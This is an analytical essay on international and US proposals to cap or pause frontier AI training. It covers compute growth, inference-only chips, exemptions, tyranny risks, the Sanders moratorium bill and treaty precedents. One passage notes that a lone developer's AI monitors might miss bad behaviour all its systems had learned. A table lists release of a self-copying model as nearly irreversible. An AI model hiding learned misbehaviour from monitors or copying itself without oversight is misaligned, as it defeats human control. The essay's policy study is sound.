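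| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| A country needs two months to restart development | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Copying supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress instead of 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never possible |
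| The leader would win 55% of the control in a race instead of half | 10.8 |
| The follower does as much safety research as the leader, under inspection | 25.5 |

Similar rivals have less time to cooperate, because a follower that does its own research isn't held back by running out of things to copy and benefits fully from every new chip. If the two countries start with equal capability, any secret advance puts one of them ahead at once. Gan finds that cooperation can last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress, but can't begin if six months are enough.

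Shared safety research makes the agreement last longer because it makes cooperation safer, and so more valuable, without changing the reward for cheating. Sharing it is one of the few terms negotiators could add without slowing the growth of compute.

The exact dates deserve little confidence because they depend on Gan's illustrative payoffs and on the assumption that overtaking a stopped leader is decisive. Gan also analyses each date separately, so the model doesn't show whether countries that foresee the end of cooperation would start cheating earlier. The shrinking window is a more reliable result because it occurs whenever compute keeps growing and the frontier doesn't move.

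Plan A expects compute to grow more slowly during its five-year pause than Gan does. At the rates it gives for 2034 to 2040, compute would take three to nine years to grow ninefold, so the pause might end before then. However, Plan A would start the pause at a much higher level of capability. *AI breakout time* (2026) argues that a violator can make a given further advance sooner if the pause begins at a higher level, because existing models do more to speed up the development of the next ones. Plan A would also give the two countries more equal compute, which shortens that time further.

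### Stopping the stock from growing

A cap could avoid most of these problems if it also limited the supply of chips that can train models. Governments could stop production altogether. *How to Catch a GPU* describes this as a feasible last resort and argues that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. But *The Closing Window* warns that a new manufacturing method might one day make enormous factories unnecessary.

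A complete halt would eventually leave AI companies short of chips to serve their customers. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years that would avoid this. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. Three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, explain the idea in the opinion piece *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (2026).

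To train a model, a chip has to calculate how each of the model's internal numbers should change and then store the new values. To answer a question, it only has to run the finished model. A designer can therefore make a chip that runs models but lacks or restricts operations that training needs. The strictest version has an approved model's numbers built into its circuits at the factory, so the owner can't change them. Such chips already exist, but few companies want them because they can't switch to the better models that soon come out. The chips would stay useful for longer during a pause.

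In the transition, governments first register existing chips and check that nobody uses them for training. Factories then switch to making inference-only chips. As these become plentiful, owners retire the old ones, so the hardware available for a renewed race shrinks. In Gan's model, the agreement clock would also stop if this hardware stock didn't grow and algorithms didn't improve.

The proposal assumes that the United States and China both want to pause and can verify each other's compliance. William Fithian told Nautilus that cheating would be hard because training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. But the number of chips needed will fall as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency only doubled each year, then after ten years about 100 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time. If it tripled each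 year, two chips would be enough. The proposal acknowledges that how long the pause can last depends on this rate. Retiring old chips would help, but governments would have to find nearly all of them.

The early years, when the old chips are still in use, may be the most difficult. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* doubts that inspectors could yet tell permitted inference from hidden training well enough to slow training substantially. It proposes standards that would give confidence, such as accounting for more than 95 percent of a chip's computation or wiping its memory every few minutes, but reports no known prototype that met any of them. The AI Futures Project suggests a simpler stopgap, requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers, but this has the same verification problem, and companies could reverse it overnight.

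Inference-only chips would not remove every kind of overhang. Companies could use them to run huge numbers of existing AI systems as researchers, which might discover better training methods even with few chips to test them on. The chip factories would also remain, so a country that left the agreement could go back to making ordinary chips. That would probably take months, which gives other countries more warning than if the chips were already in data centres. Separately, if a model built into the circuits turned out to have a dangerous flaw, its owners would have to replace the hardware.

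In the English version of their article, in Mint, the three researchers add that today's leading developers could become privileged monopolists. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that rivals make the same complaint about any freeze.

Davidson would also stop hardware growth by banning new data centres and chip factories, but would let capability rise slowly through better software. This gives up some of Plan A's safety advantages, since developers would have less compute to spend on safer designs. Developers could favour methods that work only on very large clusters, so that covert programmes couldn't use leaked software. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer but would start by allowing only software progress, because it would be easier for governments to build more chips later than to persuade owners to destroy them.

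## Exemptions and the concentration of control

Almost every proposed cap exempts someone, whether a military programme, a single official project, a few licensed companies, or companies whose best models predate the cap. Such exemptions can leave fewer groups controlling frontier AI than an open race would. That may make an accident less likely while giving the exempt groups more power.

### Who may continue

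A national security exemption would probably matter most, because armed forces can afford frontier training and have reasons to keep it secret. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would already allow lighter physical inspection of military and intelligence data centres. With no pause, companies do most frontier work, and outside researchers can test the models they sell. If companies had to stop while the armed forces continued, outsiders might never examine the most capable models. The United States and China could veto each other's exemptions, but each might approve the other's to keep its own, and their armed forces would then keep racing after the commercial race had ended.

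A government could also bring all frontier work into one project. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how the United States might do this. The Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts and direct the supply of essential materials and services. The government could use the Act to take most of the available computing power. This would in effect ban frontier training elsewhere without nationalising any company, but such a use of the law would be contested.

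Hastings-Woodhouse would have Congress create a board of technical experts with legal power to block new training runs. The project would also have internal auditors, a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe, and a way for staff to object anonymously. This is more formal scrutiny than AI companies face today, but most of it comes from inside the project. Warnings about dangerous capabilities would go to the board, senior officials and the project's own monitors, so the public might learn less than it does now. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise, but warns that a careless government project could do more damage than the status quo.

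Plan A would license several developers instead. Existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training models, but both governments would supervise them much more closely than they would with no pause. Other countries would get data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but Astral Codex Ten describes them as observers that barely vote. They wouldn't have a vote in an open race either, though they could at least try to compete.

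Companies can also keep an advantage without any special permission. Under the draft treaty, a company that had already trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP could keep using it and add up to 10²³ FLOP of further training. A newcomer could use at most 10²⁴ FLOP for a new model. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, the newcomer would need 2.6 years to make up the hundredfold difference. With no pause, a newcomer that could afford the chips could train on the same scale within months.

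But the cap would also stop the leading companies from pulling further ahead. Newcomers could distil the leaders' models or build on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that two of these, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using both models even though the cap would make it illegal to train them again.

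### Five projects or one

Suppose five projects each have an independent chance r of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − r)⁵. Replacing them with a single project of risk R lowers the total only if

R < 1 − (1 − r)⁵

The last column of the table gives the equivalent limit if two projects survive, for example one American and one Chinese.

| Risk of each of the five projects | Combined risk, and limit for a sole survivor | Limit for each of two survivors |
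|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 12.0% |
| 10% | 41.0% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 67.2% | 42.8% |

If each of the five has a 10 percent risk, the survivor can be four times as dangerous as any one of them and the total risk still falls. The survivor might even be safer than the others, because without rivals it has no competitive reason to cut safety.

The limit is lower if the projects share weaknesses. Suppose each project still has a 10 percent risk, but half of it comes from a flaw in methods that all of them use. The combined risk of the five projects would then be 27.5 percent instead of 41. If the whole risk came from the shared flaw, five projects would be no more dangerous than one, and closing four would not reduce the risk unless the remaining project became more careful.

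The calculation also assumes that every project runs to the end. Under the first-arrival assumption, the winner ends the danger from the others, so most of them never reach their most dangerous stage. If only the winner's 10 percent risk counts, the merger helps only when the one remaining project is safer than an ordinary competitor.

A lone project has nobody independent to catch its mistakes. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would have AI systems from other companies and countries watch each developer's systems for suspicious behaviour. A sole developer would have to use its own systems as monitors, and they might miss bad behaviour that all its systems had learned. One poor decision by its leaders would also affect all frontier work.

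Whoever controls the only frontier project might also use it to seize lasting power, which could be as bad as losing control of AI. If the surviving project has a 10 percent risk of an accident, and its controllers would seize power in 34 percent of cases without one, the total risk is again 41 percent. The merger would then bring no benefit, assuming that none of the five separate projects would have tried to seize power. That assumption favors the open race, since a company that won it could be just as tempted.

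### The fear of tyranny and of a permanent ban

Nora Belrose objected even to a global pause that worked. She thought the institutions needed to enforce one would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny, which she considered an existential catastrophe in itself.

Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate (not the Barnett who studied how much compute AI research needs), gave the fuller argument, comparing a country that breaks a pause to a tax haven. Governments have tried and failed for years to eliminate tax havens, because a small country gains so much by offering low taxes. The gain from advanced AI would be far larger, so he expected some country to break the pause unless a very strong global authority prevented it.

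That authority would need more control every year. Barnett noted that the price of computing had halved roughly every two to three years, so even a ban that made chips ten times as expensive would lose its effect within about a decade. Better algorithms would reduce the cost further, and they often come from small experiments and published papers. He argued that after a few decades, enforcement would mean monitoring ordinary computers and suppressing what people write, which plausibly requires a worldwide police state. He accepted that this would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was too weak.

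Barnett also worried that a temporary pause would never end. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that restrictions with no fixed expiry date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. His example was Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident, which was meant to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out. If AI companies first had to prove their systems safe, he doubted that they could do so within decades. A growing compute overhang would give officials another reason to keep extending the pause.

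Scher and colleagues designed their draft treaty to last indefinitely. They would lift it only under conditions such as a years-long record of success in alignment research and a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk a lot but might not be enough, so they see a long halt as the purpose of the agreement. They disagree with Barnett about how much danger such a halt prevents.

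This objection grows as enforcement improves. Better inspections reduce the harm from hidden programmes, foreign havens and small clusters, but they also give more power to whoever controls the inspectors. In the break-even rule, the objection reduces G, the gain from a cap that holds. Take the made-up case in which the risk is 20 percent with no pause and 10 percent if the cap holds. If a successful cap that avoids an AI catastrophe has a chance t of leading to lasting tyranny, and tyranny counts as equally bad, the total risk under it is

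10 + 0.9t percent

This reaches 20 percent when t is about 11 percent. Above that, the cap isn't justified, however likely it is to hold. In the case where the risk falls from 80 to 30 percent, t would have to reach 71 percent. When the risk falls only from 5 to 4 percent, a 1 percent chance of tyranny cancels the gain.

### Replies to the tyranny objection

International inspectors already check civilian nuclear sites and chemical plants, and neither system has produced a global tyranny. Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares Plan A to the regulation of addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories that make these medicines and pharmacies that buy from them have to register and accept inspections. Plan A would impose similar rules on chip factories, their customers and data centres. Alexander guesses that this would make the chip industry one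 of the most heavily regulated in America but would hardly affect anyone else.

The comparison is convincing as long as dangerous AI needs specialised chips. Plan A estimates that someone would have to link 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, which nobody could do in secret. A hundredfold gain in efficiency would cut that to between 0.05 and 0.1 percent for a model of the same capability. If efficiency triples each year, that gain would take 4.2 years. Alexander grants in Astral Codex Ten that stopping technological progress entirely "could require authoritarian-seeming interventions". He and Barnett therefore disagree less than they seem to. Barnett associates a police state with a pause of several decades, whereas Alexander defends an agreement that should achieve its aims before then.

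Zach Stein-Perlman replied to Barnett that people and governments would almost certainly rather abandon a pause than accept totalitarian rule. Barnett answered that such rule is not unusual, since about a quarter of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. But a cap would have to survive in every major power, and an autocracy that all of them accept is much harder to establish than an autocracy in one country.

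Scher and colleagues think the present race is more likely than their treaty to lead to authoritarian rule. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, control over the most powerful technology in the world might rest with "perhaps 1-10 individuals". Alexander expects that a winning company might merge with its government, lose a struggle with it or overthrow it, and that ordinary people would have little influence in any of these cases.

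In the example above, suppose an open race that avoids catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of ending in tyranny. The total risk with no pause then rises from 20 to 28 percent, and a successful cap would lose its benefit only if its own chance of tyranny reached 20 percent, up from 11. The reply is strongest for people who expect one company to win decisively. If several companies in different countries stayed at similar levels of capability, an open race might spread power more widely than a cap under which two governments decide who may train large models.

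### Proposed safeguards

Plan A guards against concentrated power mainly by requiring companies to publish "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo told Axios. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that this would make it easier for new companies to reach the frontier, and would let competitors and outside auditors test each company's systems instead of leaving all safety decisions to one regulator. It considers these benefits worth giving up several years of slowdown.

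Published methods can reach people whom nobody supervises. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one critic proposed restricting advanced research to people with security clearances and stationing Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another participant replied that if those researchers discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know it and could use it secretly. Secrecy limits how many people could misuse a discovery, but the people who still could are the most powerful.

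Fist, Khan and colleagues offer a less demanding version in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. One of their tests for any regulation is that it should not create an apparatus likely to concentrate power in a few companies. They want companies to publish more about what drives AI progress, but would make disclosure compulsory only for matters such as risk management and safety incidents. They would also keep some breakthroughs private if foreign companies don't yet know about them. This avoids spreading the most sensitive methods, but a new competitor would need those methods most.

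Licensing several developers is a more direct safeguard. Plan A would ban new open-weight models after 2030 but require open algorithms, so that any company with enough chips could build a comparable model. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's forecast that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute.

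That spreads power but creates more chances for an accident. Ten independent projects with a 10 percent risk each have a 65 percent chance of at least one accident. To keep that chance below the 41 percent for the original five, each project would need a risk below about 5 percent. Plan A's supervision might achieve this, but the licences would still depend on Washington and Beijing. A critic of the AI Futures Project's proposal points out that it gives the two governments no procedure for settling disagreements except bargaining and threats. The project replies that even this would be better than the present situation.

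An expiry clause could prevent a cap from lasting forever by default, because governments would have to agree to renew it and a single major power could refuse. But governments can also vote to remove the time limit. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep the nuclear weapons they already had, came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, and all five states still have nuclear weapons. An expiry date that nobody can extend would avoid this, but it may end the cap before AI is safe, and it gives every developer time to prepare for the race that follows.

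Plan A's limits on privacy are easier to drop. Under the plan, governments could inspect most of what passes through AI systems, which by the 2030s might include much of business and politics. The same critic says that the plan would guarantee "zero data retention" for at most 100,000 H100-equivalents of consumer use, meaning that companies would keep no record of what those users ask. Another 100 million H100-equivalents would have a weaker guarantee, and up to 100 billion would have none. At these ceilings, full privacy would cover about a millionth of the world's AI computing. The AI Futures Project answers that its plan would still work with much more private computing and without the ban on open-weight models.

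One commenter in that discussion thinks such concessions miss the problem. The commenter argues that for any plan that both manages the danger from AI and spreads power, there is a similar plan that manages the danger just as well but leaves power with the governments and companies that carry it out. Those governments and companies would rationally choose the second plan. Alexander shares part of this worry, since a government could adopt the ban on open-weight models without the requirement to publish algorithms. The project replies that governments could corrupt any other plan in the same way.

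The safeguards most likely to survive are those that rival governments need for their own protection. The United States would want Chinese research to be open so that it could check for dangerous work, and China would want the same from the United States. Neither government needs the other's citizens to have private conversations with AI, so protecting that privacy would depend on voters and courts, where they have any influence.

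## What a weak cap does to later agreements

A weak cap can help or hinder later agreements. Inspectors who gain experience under it could later enforce a stricter cap, and rival governments that have complied with it may trust each other to comply with tighter limits. But if the cap fails publicly, opponents will cite the failure against stronger proposals, and politicians who took a risk to support it may not do so again.

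These effects add a second term to the comparison. Let D be the number of percentage points by which the weak cap itself raises the risk of catastrophe (a negative number if it lowers the risk). Let V be the number of points that a strong cap would later remove, and s the change in the chance of getting that strong cap. The overall change in risk is

D − s × V

In these made-up cases, a strong cap would remove 20 points.

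| Direct effect of the weak cap | Change in the chance of a strong cap | Overall change in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points more risk | 15 points higher | 1 point less |
| 2 points more risk | No change | 2 points more |
| 2 points less risk | 15 points lower | 1 point more |

The effect on later agreements can therefore make a cap that is harmful on its own worth adopting, or make a useful one a mistake. V also shrinks over time as training gets more efficient, so a weak cap that leads to a strong one after ten years may have achieved very little.

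### Leicht's case against a domestic pause

Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that the kind of pause American politics would produce does badly on both terms. Americans who want to halt AI worry about jobs, the environment, concentrated wealth or human extinction, and these groups might have enough votes only if they join together. Those who worry about extinction have one of the smallest lobbies, so Leicht expects the coalition to drop their demands first when it bargains over details. Congress might then restrict the sale of AI products but leave companies free to develop stronger models internally.

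The politicians would also want a result before the next presidential primaries. Congress could pass a domestic moratorium fairly quickly, but a treaty would take much longer. A single country that refused to join could also become a haven for developers. Leicht therefore expects Congress to pass the domestic part and put off the treaty. The theory of second best implies only that a partial pause might be worse than none, but Leicht thinks a domestic pause without a treaty probably would be worse.

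Leicht also expects harm if the campaign fails. Moderate politicians can show they aren't against technology by condemning a pause. The Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the idea within hours of a moratorium bill's introduction. In some movements, radicals make moderates with similar aims look reasonable. Leicht doubts this could happen here, because no moderates are proposing a milder pause.

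A supporter of a pause replied online that the national security establishment would fight a unilateral pause, so the president would either veto it or negotiate an international one. The supporter also argued that fear of extinction strong enough to make a pause popular would influence its terms too. A compromise might then rely on monitoring built into chips. The supporter found it far-fetched that safety advocates would have just enough power to start a pause but too little to design it, as Leicht's scenario requires.

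The supporter also rejected Leicht's alternative of transparency rules, then independent audits, then narrow laws to fix whatever problems the audits reveal. The plan doesn't cover the possibility that the audits will show that only a global pause would make the risk acceptable.

Leicht answered that the veto argument depends on security officials being strong enough to delay a popular law for months or years, but unable or unwilling to stop it. A movement that had persuaded sixty senators would probably also have persuaded the president. Leicht also thought it quite plausible that safety advocates would have enough power to do harm but not enough to steer the result, since they could damage their own cause just by attaching it to a movement they don't control.

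Leicht added that a pause could ruin today's AI companies by scaring off their investors. Determined developers might then look for methods that need fewer chips and are harder for governments to detect. This is a stronger version of the worry that a cap redirects research, and Leicht offers no more evidence for it than other critics do.

Leicht is more convincing about the veto than about the coalition. If the coalition is too marginal to pass a law, it can't pass a harmful one, so most of the damage would have to come from the failed campaign. Leicht's forecast also assumed fairly stable politics, but American politics has changed a lot since the spring of 2026.

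### The data-centre moratorium bill

Leicht was responding to the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. The bill would stop all construction and upgrading of AI data centres. Work could resume only after Congress passed laws that did all of the following and explicitly ended the moratorium:

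- require federal approval of AI products before their release
- share the economic gains from AI with workers
- protect communities from higher electricity bills and environmental damage, and let them reject new data centres

The bill wouldn't limit the size of training runs, and the conditions for ending the moratorium don't depend on a treaty or on what foreign developers do.

The bill's export clause is meant to prevent havens. As soon as the bill became law, the government would have to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centres or other large-scale AI work to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country could qualify at first, since even the United States doesn't have such laws yet. The clause would give other governments a reason to regulate AI. But the required laws also cover matters such as union jobs, so a country might supervise dangerous training well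 and still be unable to buy chips. Leicht's doubts about export controls also apply to this clause.

Neither chamber has voted on the bill. At the end of August, LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) listed Sanders as the only Senate sponsor, and its *US HB9442* (2026) listed fifteen House sponsors, all Democrats. The November midterm elections gave the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027* reports an NBC exit poll in which 76 percent of voters opposed new data centres in their communities.

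Two weeks after the election, several House Democrats and members-elect urged Congress to pass the bill, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The Republican senator Josh Hawley has also called for a moratorium. But bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House committee that handles the bill, would be an important ally. *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium* (Siegel, 2026) reports that he came out for one in June. The bill would still normally need sixty votes in the Senate, and President Trump, whose administration wants more data centres, could veto it.

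So far, milder measures have done better. In November the Senate voted 62 to 33 for a bill that would make large data centres pay more of the cost of expanding the electricity grid, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*. *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* (Saxena, 2026) describes a planned House package on electricity costs, water use and secrecy agreements. The economist Matt Hasan, in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), distinguishes a coalition that demands accountability from one that is ready to halt construction nationally.

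These bills fit Leicht's prediction that moderates would adopt the most popular complaints about AI and leave out catastrophic risk. They also reduce the chance of the harmful domestic pause that Leicht fears, because legislators can use them to respond to angry voters without halting anything.

### The case for acting early

If governments wait until they can agree on a strong cap, the cap may no longer work. *The Closing Window* comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and takes the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues as its model. It describes fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

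| Difficulty of reversing it | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Training keeps getting more efficient; a new kind of AI needs much less training compute; somebody builds a catastrophically dangerous model, releases it, or releases one that can survive and copy itself without human help |
| Difficult | Chips spread too widely to track; chip production spreads to many factories; developers learn to train models across many small sites; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more countries, or the United States and China go to war |
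| Reversible | Chip owners learn to defeat monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; countries refuse inspections; leaders are unwilling to enforce the rules |

Building a dangerous model is hard to reverse because a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. The best open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and no government can prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to control what people run on small clusters as well as what they train on large ones.

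Nobody knows how close any of these developments is to a point of no return, so *The Closing Window* recommends acting early. Its ratings are informed judgements, and it doesn't estimate how likely each development is. It also warns that governments expecting a cap may stockpile chips during long negotiations.

Some supporters of an immediate pause argue that a first pause would make a second more likely. Governments would already have the inspectors and procedures, and people who think AI can't be stopped would have seen it done. In an online discussion, one critic gave the Covid pandemic as a counterexample. Many people came to think that the restrictions had not been worth it, so governments might find it harder to impose them again. A supporter replied that lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, whereas most people would hardly notice a pause in AI research. That seems right for a short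 pause, though a fall in technology shares would affect many people's savings.

Another participant gave about even odds that an early pause would make a later one more likely. The participant thought an early pause might discredit the idea of pausing if it began before AI was clearly dangerous and let China catch up.

People already disagreed about partial pauses in 2023. One participant in that year's debate wanted a worldwide pause but was unsure about anything less. The participant thought an American law against training runs larger than those behind the best models of the time, with broad public support, would probably be good because it would show the world how seriously the United States took the danger. This held even if enforcement was weak at first, no other country had joined, and chips and algorithms kept improving. But the participant thought a pause by executive order would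 be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president would probably cancel it.

Both pauses were very incomplete. The participant preferred the first because it had more support and seemed more likely to last. This suggests that a weak cap's effect on later agreements depends more on its political support than on how much it covers. However, the participant had little confidence in either judgement, and nobody has tested them.

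### Preparing before any slowdown

Fist and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, a think tank, want to prepare the tools for a slowdown without committing to one. They aren't certain that the benefits of a slowdown would outweigh the harms. If one became necessary, they would first define the point at which automated AI research becomes dangerous. Companies that passed it would then get incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI.

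Until then, they would accept only measures that impose little burden, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never appears. They would also reject measures that put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, which most weak caps would do by restricting only the developers who obey. But Fist and colleagues worry that if governments don't prepare, a political backlash will lead to badly designed measures such as broad bans on data centres.

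Fist and colleagues agree in practice with much of *The Closing Window*, although it takes the danger far more seriously. It recommends that governments track AI chips, find ways to tell training from other uses, require companies to report dangerous capabilities, and exchange information with China about where large data centres are. None of these steps would halt development. Fist and colleagues also want more transparency, research on verification and preparation for diplomacy. *The Closing Window* cites the START treaties as evidence that rivals can accept intrusive inspections, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

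Fist and colleagues also favor extending the American lead over China to gain time and leverage in negotiations. China might respond by hurrying, which would make an agreement harder to reach.

Preparing for a cap costs little, but training becomes more efficient and companies build stronger models in the meantime. Tracking chips wouldn't prevent any of the five developments that *The Closing Window* describes as almost impossible to reverse. Suppose governments have a 20 percent chance of achieving a strong cap if they try now and a 30 percent chance if they prepare first, but each year of preparation carries a 15 percent chance that a strong cap becomes impossible. After two years, their chance is 0.85² × 30, or about 22 percent, slightly better than trying now. After three years, it is about 18 percent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why people who support the same preparations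 may disagree about how long to spend on them.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the best example of a weak agreement that became strong. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. The original version required rich countries only to halve their use by the end of the 1990s, which wouldn't have stopped chlorine from CFCs from building up in the upper atmosphere. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996.

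The Montreal Protocol was fairly easy to strengthen. Scientific panels reviewed the evidence at least every four years, and members could then tighten the limits on chemicals already in the agreement by a two-thirds vote, which bound everyone without a new round of ratification. Members also restricted trade with countries outside the protocol. In 1990 they set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for compliance, and China and India joined soon afterwards.

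A compute cap could copy some of this. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts chip exports to non-members, and the export clause in the Sanders bill would put similar pressure on other countries. Voting is harder to copy because the draft treaty lets either the United States or China block any lasting change, and neither seems likely to let other countries outvote it on a technology it considers so important.

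CFCs also had good substitutes, which kept refrigerators just as cold. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it could sell the replacements. Under a compute cap, companies could still earn money from existing models, but a government that hoped to gain a decisive military advantage from stronger models would find the existing ones a poor substitute.

Scientists can also measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A secret training run leaves no such trace in the air, so inspectors would need access to chips or people.

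The first limits on CFCs were weak, but they still helped because every tonne that factories didn't release spared some ozone. A weak compute cap, by contrast, might do no good if a rival built the same dangerous model.

### The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also started with large gaps, and people still disagree about how much it has achieved. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Free Beacon opinion piece, uses it to argue against an AI treaty. Four countries besides the five the treaty recognised have acquired nuclear weapons, and the article credits American military protection, more than the treaty, with keeping allies from building their own.

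Three of those four countries (India, Israel and Pakistan) never joined the treaty. North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty is not the only reason the number stayed below his estimate. Countries that didn't want nuclear weapons gave up little by signing, so many of them might have stayed without the bomb anyway.

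Inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty improved after a very public failure. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had mainly checked the nuclear material that governments declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they found that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more sites. Countries can refuse it, but most have accepted. An earlier failure also led to stricter rules. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, the main exporters of nuclear technology began to coordinate their controls.

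These failures didn't discredit the treaty, partly because its most powerful members still wanted it. They had kept their own nuclear weapons, and Iraq's cheating gave them no reason to let other countries build them. A compute cap would require the United States and China to limit their own computing. If either caught the other cheating, it might leave instead of asking for better inspections. The nuclear treaty is therefore a better precedent for keeping advanced chips from other countries than for limiting the two leaders.

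The nuclear and ozone regimes both had institutions before they had limits. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, eleven years before they opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members to study the ozone layer and share information, but didn't require them to cut CFCs. This supports preparing before setting limits, though the first limits on CFCs followed only two years later.

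Members of an AI agreement might also have less time to correct its mistakes. The Montreal Protocol's members agreed on stricter limits after three years, and the IAEA took six years to respond to the discovery in Iraq. If training efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ after three years and about 10²³ after six. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a correction after three years would come in time to prevent that model from being trained within the limit, but one after six years would be nearly two years late. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, both corrections would be too late.
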